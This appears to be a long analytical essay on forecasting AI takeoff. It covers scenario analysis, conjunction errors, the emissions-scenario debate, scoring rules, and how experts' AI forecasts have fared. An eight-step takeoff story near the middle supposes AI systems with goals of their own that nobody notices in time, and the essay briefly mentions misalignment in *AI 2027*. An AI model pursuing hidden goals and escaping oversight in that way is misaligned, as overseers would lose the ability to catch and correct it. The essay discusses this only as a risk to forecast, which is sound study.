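Adding a takeoff of under one month to the invented regret table, with losses of 200 for waiting, 150 for safeguards and 60 for restrictions, changes their largest regrets to 140, 90 and 60 respectively. The minimax-regret choice then switches from safeguards to restrictions. Nobody has said how likely such a takeoff is. If it had a 1% chance, taken from the 26% for takeoffs under a year, waiting would still have the lowest expected loss. A minimax-regret planner doesn't have to give the new case a probability, but must either count it fully or leave it out.

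Gan's comparison has the same problem. To justify calling 36 months a slow case, he cites the AI Futures Model's published forecasts for the same stretch, whose medians range from 9 to 18 months and whose 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Every forecaster therefore gives more than a 10% chance to a takeoff longer than 36 months, so 36 months is far from extreme. The side-by-side comparison also has no case shorter than 18 months, although every forecast gives such a takeoff at least a 50% chance.

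Scenario discovery results also depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. In the twelve-month example, the plan fails in 26% of cases when ε ranges up to 0.78. Doubling that upper limit raises the share to 61%, even though there is no new evidence about AI. Reading the share of failed runs as a probability of failure therefore treats an arbitrary range as a forecast.

Supporters of the approach can reply that it needs much weaker judgements than a full forecast does. Lempert and colleagues recommend generating enough futures that one comes close to whatever happens, and having the computer search for cases in which a favoured policy fails. This leaves less room to omit an inconvenient case, although people still choose the ranges and the equations. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the computation is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

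A stronger reply is that some results do not depend on the probabilities. The twelve-month plan fails when ε exceeds 0.12 × d, whatever range the analyst chose for either input. Forecasters who disagree about ε can all use that boundary if they accept the growth equation.

Analysts can then add probabilities last, and only as precisely as the decision requires. In the original regret table, with the chance of a one-to-three-year takeoff held at 17%, building safeguards has a lower expected loss than waiting if the chance of a takeoff under one year is above 29%. Forecasters who put that chance at 40% and 70% can therefore agree not to wait, but a better estimate would be worth getting if their forecasts were 26% and 30%, because those fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

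## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Analysts can leave probabilities until the end of a study, but readers form an impression of a scenario's likelihood straight away. They tend to overestimate it when the scenario is detailed. Each added detail is one more thing that has to happen, so it can only lower the chance that the whole scenario comes true, yet readers often find the longer version more believable.

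### Why detail persuades

The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability that either one happens. People who judge the combination more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested for it on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

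Every future with both events includes a suspension, so the two averages are inconsistent. But the experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The first group may have overlooked invasion, a real route to a suspension that the second group considered because of the story. Someone who finds a takeoff story convincing should therefore either raise their probability of takeoff in general to at least that of the story or lower their probability of the story.

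Tversky and Kahneman also ruled out the explanation that people merely misunderstand the word "probable". They offered students $25 if their chosen sequence of colours came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green and two red faces. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, but 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer one.

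### Multiplying the steps

A critic of takeoff stories can turn the conjunction rule into arithmetic. Suppose a story needs eight things to happen:

1. AI companies keep finding money and chips.
2. AI automates coding.
3. AI automates the rest of AI research.
4. The returns to research stay above 1.
5. Experiments don't run short of compute.
6. No government stops the process.
7. The resulting systems have goals of their own.
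8. Nobody notices in time.

If a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8^8, or about 17%. A reader who finds every step likely could easily guess a much higher number.

The probability of an eight-step story is very sensitive to the probability of each step. At 90% per step the story has a 43% chance, and at 70% it has a 6% chance. A total of 20% requires about 82% per step, and 2% requires about 61%. Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so few people could say with confidence whether a given step is closer to 61% or 82%. Multiplying the steps is therefore a good way to show that a long story is less likely than it feels, but a much less reliable way to estimate its probability.

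The combined probability of all eight steps also covers a narrower outcome than most planners care about. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks evidence of misalignment in October 2027. If the leak came in September instead, the story would be wrong, but nobody preparing for a takeoff would need a new plan. A scenario like this usually represents a family of similar paths, and the family is more likely than any one of them. Someone who only wants to know whether a fast takeoff will happen can drop the last two steps, which raises the probability from 17% to 26%.

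Some of the remaining steps may not be necessary either. In the earlier grid of four takeoffs, a stall in compute delayed the acceleration by only about six months when r was 1.4. Multiplying by the chance that compute keeps growing would therefore exclude many futures in which a fast takeoff happens anyway. Having several routes to the same outcome also makes it more likely. If three independent routes each have a 17% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43%. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who judge by scenarios tend to underestimate the probability of such outcomes, because each route looks unlikely on its own.

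The most common mistake in the calculation is to estimate each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If a forecaster gives each of eight steps an 80% chance without considering the others, the chance that all eight happen could be anything from zero to 80%. One hidden cause, such as AI learning research skills quickly, could make nearly all of them happen together. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 56%.

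A critic also chooses how many steps to divide a scenario into. A forecast of slow, uneventful progress depends on many things going a certain way too, and an opponent could just as easily split it into eight steps. One blogger who writes AI scenarios describes the resulting stalemate, in which pessimists present particular disasters, optimists present particular successes, and each side finds the other's stories easy to refute. Neither side learns much about what share of possible futures go badly.

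### What scenarios do to people's estimates

Working through several scenarios can produce another kind of incoherence. In scenario exercises that the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005, experts gave probabilities to sets of outcomes that covered every possibility, and the probabilities added up to more than 1. This can happen when people consider each outcome separately, find a story that leads to it, and raise its probability without lowering the others.

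A planner who reads stories about short, medium and long takeoffs might give them probabilities of 40%, 50% and 45%, which add up to 135%. Dividing each by 1.35 gives about 30%, 37% and 33%, which is coherent. But if the short takeoff got 40% only because its story was the best written, its probability will still be too high after the division.

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper on how security officials use fictional scenarios about AI, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that even when decision-makers have several scenarios, they often anchor on one, which narrows their view of the future. Having several scenarios can also make it harder to judge how likely each one is. Frightening scenarios also tend to make people confuse what could happen with what probably will.

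The way a question is asked can greatly change the estimates people give. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Although the second group is part of the first, 65% of the students gave it a higher figure. The error rate fell to 25% when students were asked for the number out of 100 men instead, and to 11% in a group that first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Monte Carlo simulations already produce counts, so takeoff modellers can apply this finding by reporting how many of 10,000 runs have an early start, how many have a fast takeoff and how many have both.

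Stating a probability also makes it harder to ignore contrary evidence. In his study of political experts, Tetlock distinguished open-minded "foxes" from "hedgehogs", who were more attached to a single theory. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by an outcome changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their own earlier odds required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. If the evidence called for raising the chance of a fast takeoff from 20% to 50%, a typical fox would raise it to about 38% and a typical hedgehog to about 26%. Readers could not measure that shortfall if the expert had published a scenario without probabilities.

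### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate researchers argued about the same problem in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had recently published 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse-gas emissions, produced with six computer models. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* gave none of them a probability. One of its reasons was that some uncertainty comes from factors that modellers don't know about and so leave out, and nobody can quantify that uncertainty.

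The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted scenarios to carry probabilities, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001) that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises his side's argument that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably do it themselves, without the techniques that experts use to control well-known biases.

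Two months after Schneider's article, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in the same journal with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wrote that researchers need to study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had been the lead author of the emissions scenarios.

Schneider's prediction about readers came true almost at once. In July 2001, two climate modellers who needed probabilities for their own projections treated 35 of the emissions scenarios as equally likely. Readers could easily do the same with takeoff scenarios. Giving equal weight to the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios puts the chance of its Take-off scenario at 20%, and giving equal weight to the four OECD scenarios puts the chance of accelerating progress at 25%. Neither group meant to publish such a number, and cutting the Plateau scenario would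 have raised the Centre's figure for Take-off to 25%.

Three years later, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) made the fullest case against assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios, in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accept that probabilities work well for many problems, including some physical quantities in climate models, but object to using them for emissions, which depend on social and economic forces that affect one another and change over time. The 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th, so a distribution fitted to the past could mislead. They also expect officials to believe whichever experts' probabilities suit their values, in which case publishing official numbers would not remove the politics that Schneider's side worried about.

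They would start with policies instead, as scenario discovery does, and use probabilities at the end to calculate how likely a bad case would have to be before a planner should abandon the preferred policy. In one climate study, the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on the chances of severe damage and of high climate variability. The other uncertainties hardly affected the choice, so officials had two probabilities to debate instead of dozens.

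Lempert and colleagues concede that their approach is in many ways more subjective than the usual one, because planners must choose the futures in which they remain vulnerable. They also think ordinary probabilities are likely more useful where science can define the limits of a problem, or where a planner has few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. The second exception could matter greatly in a takeoff, because restrictions that help in a fast takeoff have serious drawbacks in a slow one.

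Climate researchers have since moved partway towards Schneider's position. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares standard climate scenarios with probabilistic simulations from four models of the economy and the climate. It finds that SSP5-8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, is unlikely for the second half of the century. Takeoff forecasters could try the same comparison, but their models often give probabilities for different events, and there are no past takeoffs to check the models against.

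### A fast takeoff at 2% or 20%

Suppose a government's advisers disagree about whether the chance of a fast takeoff is 2% or 20%. The government is considering two measures, each of which would prevent 100 units of harm if a fast takeoff happened. Preparations, such as emergency plans and staff who can evaluate AI systems, would cost 1 unit, while restrictions on AI training would cost 10. The expected net benefit of a measure is the probability of a fast takeoff times 100, minus the measure's cost.

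| Measure | Cost | Worthwhile above | Net benefit at 2% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparations | 1 | 1% | 1 | 19 |
| Restrictions | 10 | 10% | −8 | 10 |

The preparations are worth buying whichever adviser is right. For the restrictions, the disagreement decides the answer.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that the government prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI) without settling how likely it is, and that forecasts be used to structure scenarios. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers directed and checked it. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They compare it to a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners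 may disagree about how likely such events are, but they prepare for those that are plausible, consequential and demanding.

RAND's advice is sound for inexpensive measures, and the report lists several that would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050, including technical expertise, evaluation of AI systems and ways to track their progress. For security measures, the report recommends assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be much worse than building evaluation capacity too early.

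The report also points out that a 20% forecast is little help in judging whether a given action would change the outcome. The table assumes that restrictions prevent 100 units of harm, which hides this problem. If they prevented only 40, they would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 25%, and the government should reject them even if the more worried adviser were right. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the speed of progress would change under a particular policy.

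RAND offers less guidance on the expensive measure. It says aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short. It asks governments to state that assumption and reassess it when certain signs appear, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But it also warns against treating these signs as automatic triggers, since AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without much change in policy. A government that followed this advice would prepare now and postpone the restrictions, which could be a mistake if the takeoff left little time between the sign and the danger.

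Calling a disaster plausible also implicitly judges its probability. A government can't prepare fully for every disaster someone considers plausible, and if it has a list of 20 dangers and money for five plans, it has to rank the dangers somehow. The report recognises the risk of overspending, since people could use the difference in costs to defend almost any precaution. It also notes that premature regulation could favour large companies and discourage research that nobody would then see. Deciding when a precaution has gone too far requires at least a rough probability.

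The blogger VipulNaik (2014) argued in *Claim* that most effort should go into scenarios, because AI progress was so uncertain that asking experts for dates would produce false precision. A commenter asked, "Why wouldn't you do both?" The AI Futures Project now publishes both a story and probability distributions. The story can show a government which decisions it might face, such as whether to stop a company after a whistleblower's warning, and the distributions can help it decide how much to spend preparing for them.

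To use the project's work here, the government would need the probability of a fast takeoff within its planning period. Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from AC to ASI in under a year, and his median for AC was January 2030. If the speed of a takeoff didn't depend on when it began, there would be about a 15% chance that AC arrives by January 2030 and leads to such a takeoff. That is enough to justify the restrictions in the table. But a slightly more sceptical forecaster could halve the figure and reverse the decision, and Lifland's date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The calculation is still useful because the advisers can see which number they disagree about.

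Publishing distributions doesn't guarantee that people will use them, and many readers still took the date in *AI 2027* for a prediction. In an online discussion, one critic of scenario writing said he saw the future as a cloud of possibilities, and that a detailed path would make him look confident in a model he didn't hold. Others replied that they also saw many possible futures, but found that people think better about a specific story, and that writing one sometimes reveals an important consideration the author had missed.

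Montgomery and Nelson give an example of the damage caused by relying on one dominant story. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, even though one was highly unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the military to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely. Governments that planned only for a race to superintelligence could make a similar mistake. They could cut safety checks to save time, which would increase the danger from a takeoff that might otherwise have been slow.

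Their paper also identifies two opposite ways to mishandle a 2% chance. Before the 11 September attacks, American agencies did not act on warnings about aircraft being used as weapons because they thought the plot very unlikely. Later, under the "one percent doctrine", officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, which contributed to excessive fear of Iraqi weapons programmes. In the table, rounding 2% down to zero would lead the government to reject the preparations even though they are worthwhile. Rounding it up to 100% would make the restrictions appear to have a net benefit of 90 units, when their expected result is a loss of 8.

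Montgomery and Nelson advise spreading attention over many scenarios and focusing on impacts where nobody can estimate the probabilities. They still need a way to exclude far-fetched cases, so they suggest changing as little as possible about the present, and they give an imminent "singularity" as an example of an assumption to avoid. A planner who followed that rule in 2020 would have left out fast takeoffs, in effect treating their probability as zero. METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve at about twice the earlier rate makes that exclusion much harder to defend, though it doesn't show that a fast takeoff is coming.

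If the government considers its two advisers equally credible and has to decide today, it can use the average of their estimates, 11%. The restrictions then have an expected net benefit of 1 unit, so they are barely worth imposing. If the government could first find out which adviser was right, it would impose them only in the 20% case, and the expected net benefit would rise to 5 units. Better forecasting would therefore be worth up to 4 units, four times the cost of the preparations. It would be worth less if the answer came too late for the restrictions to prevent most of the harm.

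## What calibrated forecasting can check, and what it cannot

If one adviser gives an AI takeoff scenario a 2% chance and another gives it 20%, a government would normally choose between them by checking how their earlier forecasts turned out. This works well for weather and elections, where hundreds of forecasts can be compared with outcomes. No AI takeoff has yet happened from start to finish, so the government can test its advisers only on other questions.

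### Calibration, sharpness and scoring rules

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't very useful. Suppose that 60 out of 200 events happen. Someone who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A better forecaster gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 happen. These forecasts are just as well calibrated and also sharper, meaning closer to 0% or 100%.

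A scoring rule combines both qualities into one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the example, the constant 30% forecast averages 0.21 and the sharper forecasts average 0.09. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, and scores closer to zero are better.

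| Score for a 30% forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Log | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | ln 0.7 = −0.36 |

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

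The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. The expected log score is q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, where the score is highest.

Not every plausible rule is proper. The table shows expected results for someone who believes 30%, including the plain absolute error.

| Reported probability | Brier | Log | Absolute error |
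|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | Minus infinity | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.22 | −0.64 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 2% chance would minimize their expected absolute error by reporting 0%. The Brier and log scores are both proper, so they reward reporting 2%, but by very different amounts. Reporting 0% instead raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.0004, while the expected log penalty becomes infinite. For a possible catastrophe, the log score therefore discourages rounding down more strongly.

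### One takeoff is very little evidence

Suppose one adviser gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance and another gives it 20%. If the takeoff is fast, the 30% adviser gave 1.5 times as much probability to what happened (0.30/0.20). If it is slow, the 20% adviser gave only 1.14 times as much (0.80/0.70). A government that had trusted them equally should then favour the 30% adviser by 60 to 40 after a fast takeoff, or the 20% adviser by 53 to 47 after a slow one.

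If 30% were the right figure, each takeoff would on average add 0.3 · ln 1.5 + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.8), or 0.028, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the 30% adviser. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or 3.0, so the government would need to watch about 106 independent takeoffs.

A wider disagreement is easier to settle, but only if a fast takeoff happens. If one adviser gives a fast takeoff a 2% chance and another gives it 20%, a fast takeoff would favour the second adviser by a factor of 10, while a slow one would favour the first by a factor of only 1.2. The evidence from a fast takeoff would also come too late to help with the decision.

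Scoring a whole distribution of takeoff lengths helps slightly. A two-year takeoff would favour Lifland's December 2025 judgement over his model by a factor of 1.8 (a probability of 30% against 17%). A five-year takeoff would favour the model by a factor of 1.4 (57% against 40%).

Scoring also fails if nobody survives to do it. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, concerned experts gave a 20% chance to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.12%. Reaching 2100 without one would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25. A catastrophe would favour the concerned experts by a factor of 167, but it might leave nobody to score the forecasts.

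### Deciding what happened

People can score a forecast only if they agree on how to define the outcome. Sarma and colleagues cite two well-known definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the step from human-level AI to superintelligence fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A ten-month takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and either fast or slow by Christiano's, depending on how the economy grows.

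Question writers sometimes avoid the problem by letting people decide the answer. One forecasting question asks whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry figures, economists and other specialists every month, asks whether more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. This guarantees an answer, but forecasters then have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology.

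Asking panellists to predict the panel's later judgement can lead researchers to misread the answers. Suppose panellists have to say what share of the panel will later describe AI progress as rapid. Someone who is sure the panel will split evenly might say 50%, and so might someone who thinks it equally likely that everyone or nobody will choose "rapid". Researchers would be wrong to read either answer as a 50% probability of rapid progress. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discussed an error of this kind involving the panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the Institute revised its report.

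Wording also has large effects in surveys of AI researchers. According to Sarma and colleagues, respondents to a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap makes sense if full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But framing a question differently moves the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Subtracting one survey date from another is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the length of a takeoff, since the wording alone could produce a gap longer than most of the takeoffs in dispute.

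### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a takeoff forecast could affect the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. The chip industry then used it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast of rapid AI progress could similarly attract money and staff to AI companies. It could also prevent that progress if governments respond by slowing AI down.

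Suppose that publishing a forecast of p leads governments to act, so that the chance of a fast takeoff becomes 40% − p/2. A forecast of 40% lowers the chance to 20%, and a forecast of 20% lowers it to 30%. Only a forecast of about 27% matches the resulting chance.

An honest forecast is also no longer guaranteed to get the best expected score. In this example, the expected Brier score is 2p² − 1.3p + 0.4, which is lowest at p = 32.5%, when the actual chance is about 24%. A forecaster who cared only about the score would exaggerate slightly, and one who cared about safety might exaggerate much more, because publishing a higher number makes the takeoff less likely to be fast.

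Forecasters can avoid some of this by stating the policy they assume, as the AI Futures Project does when it excludes deliberate slowdowns. But if a slowdown happens, nobody can score the forecast.

### The record on nearer AI questions

LEAP's panellists have recently been too cautious about AI test scores. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

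A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points. Four leading models had each solved one problem, with three different problems solved between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The problems also change over time, and the forecasting question counts the highest score, so one lucky result can determine the outcome. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but the test is much weaker evidence of how far they misjudged AI's actual ability.

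They were also cautious about time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert expected the longest task that AI completes with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave a median of 3.5 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

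The experts' median forecast for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes 1.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon kept to that pace, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' median therefore implies a marked slowdown.

In the same survey, the median AGI date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the survey's demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The dates also assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance.

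That condition makes a large difference. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts give roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their overall probability reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of their conditional distribution. The median of that distribution is 2050 and its 75th percentile is 2065, so the 50% date falls somewhere in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because medians from many people don't multiply exactly. The figures also don't measure takeoff speed, because they date a single milestone.

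Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on RE-Bench and on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and fairly close on two other tests. But the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low, likely in part because some respondents expected the test to be hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend.

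### Older tournaments

The largest earlier exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, those with known answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
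|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster progress in language models probably explains all four outcomes, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them would. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65, far more than a single takeoff could. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

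Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Raising these forecasts on the assumption that forecasters always underestimate technological progress would have increased the error.

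Earlier results were even worse. A review published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasts on the platform Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a tournament on AI questions. Most of those questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sarma and colleagues also cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'.

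### Whether short-range skill carries over

The 2022 tournament gives little support for governments picking advisers on takeoff by how well they forecast test scores. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions. With 38 questions, much of the difference between two people's scores is luck, which would hide a moderate link. The participants were also fairly similar in skill, whereas members of the public scored far worse. A bad record is therefore a reason to discount an adviser, but if two advisers with good records disagree, we can't use their records to decide who is right.

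There is little evidence about forecasts over longer horizons. Open Philanthropy's review found no strong sign that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a benchmark on which superforecasters still beat AI forecasters, but most of the questions resolved so far are those with the shortest horizons.

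In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, and even the median of all their forecasts did no better than the formula. Extending the trend works well on short-term questions, but a takeoff with r above 1 would break the trend. Forecasters who had scored well by extending it could then make their worst errors when accuracy matters most. The experts who underestimated AI test results made a different mistake, since many predicted a slowdown that didn't come.

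A forecaster's review of their own predictions in Planned Obsolescence (2026) shows how little a few short questions can settle. In January 2026, the forecaster named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI had done or probably done three of the likelier tasks, including solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but it had not clearly done any of the other seven. One of those seven was to write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. AI had proved new results, but critics doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper alone.

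If AI completes four of the likelier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated, even though the author judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) had already called the January forecasts for software tasks much too conservative. Calibration on yes-or-no questions about December can hide an error about speed, because such questions don't distinguish a task done in February from one done in November.

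Even so, the author did not automatically raise the probability of an intelligence explosion. People choose forecasting questions partly because they are easy to specify, and easily specified tasks are unusually easy for AI.

Questions about the pace of AI research are more relevant. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive distribution gave the November 2026 speed-up a probability below 4%. If the speed-up happened, a forecaster who had given it 20% would have gained at least a factor of five in likelihood over that distribution. But METR's range is so wide that it is unclear whether the speed-up happened.

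### Forecasts for each scenario

Forecasters can also attach probabilities to scenarios and predict what would follow from each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) did this with 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 very accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

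Even the slow scenario includes considerable progress. For example, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Respondents had to choose the closest scenario, so anyone who expected AI to stall would also have had to choose "slow".

The table combines the economists' probabilities with their forecasts of the share of American adults working or looking for work, as published in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

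| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Labour force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 55.0% |

Readers can check forecasts in this form for consistency straight away. Weighting the three rates by their probabilities gives 57.6%, close to the economists' unconditional forecast of 58%. A large mismatch would have shown that the economists hadn't thought about the scenarios when making their unconditional forecast.

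The study also found that differences between scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variance in economists' forecasts, a result quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). For labour force participation, the three rates in the table are only a few points apart, while the 80% interval within the rapid scenario runs from 45.5% to 61%. If economists were equally uncertain in the other scenarios, knowing which scenario to expect would remove only about 5% of the variance.

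That result depends on how economists think rapid AI progress would affect the economy. For 2050, they expect growth of 3.5% a year in the rapid scenario, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%. Epoch AI's GATE model produced growth of more than 30% a year around full automation. Full automation is a stronger condition than the rapid scenario, but much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about bottlenecks. Knowing the scenario would be far more valuable to someone who trusted GATE.

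Observers can score only one of the three sets of forecasts, because only one scenario will be the closest match to what happens. If the economists' probabilities are right, there is an 86% chance that nobody will ever score the forecasts for rapid progress, which are the most useful for takeoff planning. If rapid progress arrives, it may also be difficult to measure. Some respondents thought that American GDP might no longer be a meaningful measure in such a world.

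### Trees of conditional questions

Some near-term questions are more informative than others about a distant outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such questions about whether AI will cause human extinction before 2100. They asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters which earlier events would change their estimates most, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how each answer would change their view of the risk.

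The value of a question depends on how much its answer could change a forecast and how likely that change is. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, and some event has a 25% chance of happening by 2028. If it happens, the forecaster's estimate will rise to 50%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 10%. Learning the answer lowers the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.13. Certainty about the takeoff would lower it to zero, so the question is worth 19% of the maximum. A question about an event that would raise the estimate to 95%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, is worth less than 4%.

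Interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The best interview question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. It scored only 6.3% of the maximum for informativeness, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

With eight forecasters, these numbers are rough. They also measure how much the forecasters expect to change their minds, not how strongly the event is linked to the outcome, so all eight could rate a question highly while misunderstanding the link. In 2030, researchers will be able to check whether the events happened as often as predicted and whether the forecasters revised their views as promised, but the link to 2100 will remain untested. The revisions need checking because Tetlock's experts usually revised less than their own earlier odds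 required.

Researchers could apply the same method to takeoff by asking sceptics and believers which results in the next two years would bring their estimates closest together. If they gave the same answers to every near-term question, no evidence from those two years could settle their disagreement.

### Questions tied to a scenario's milestones

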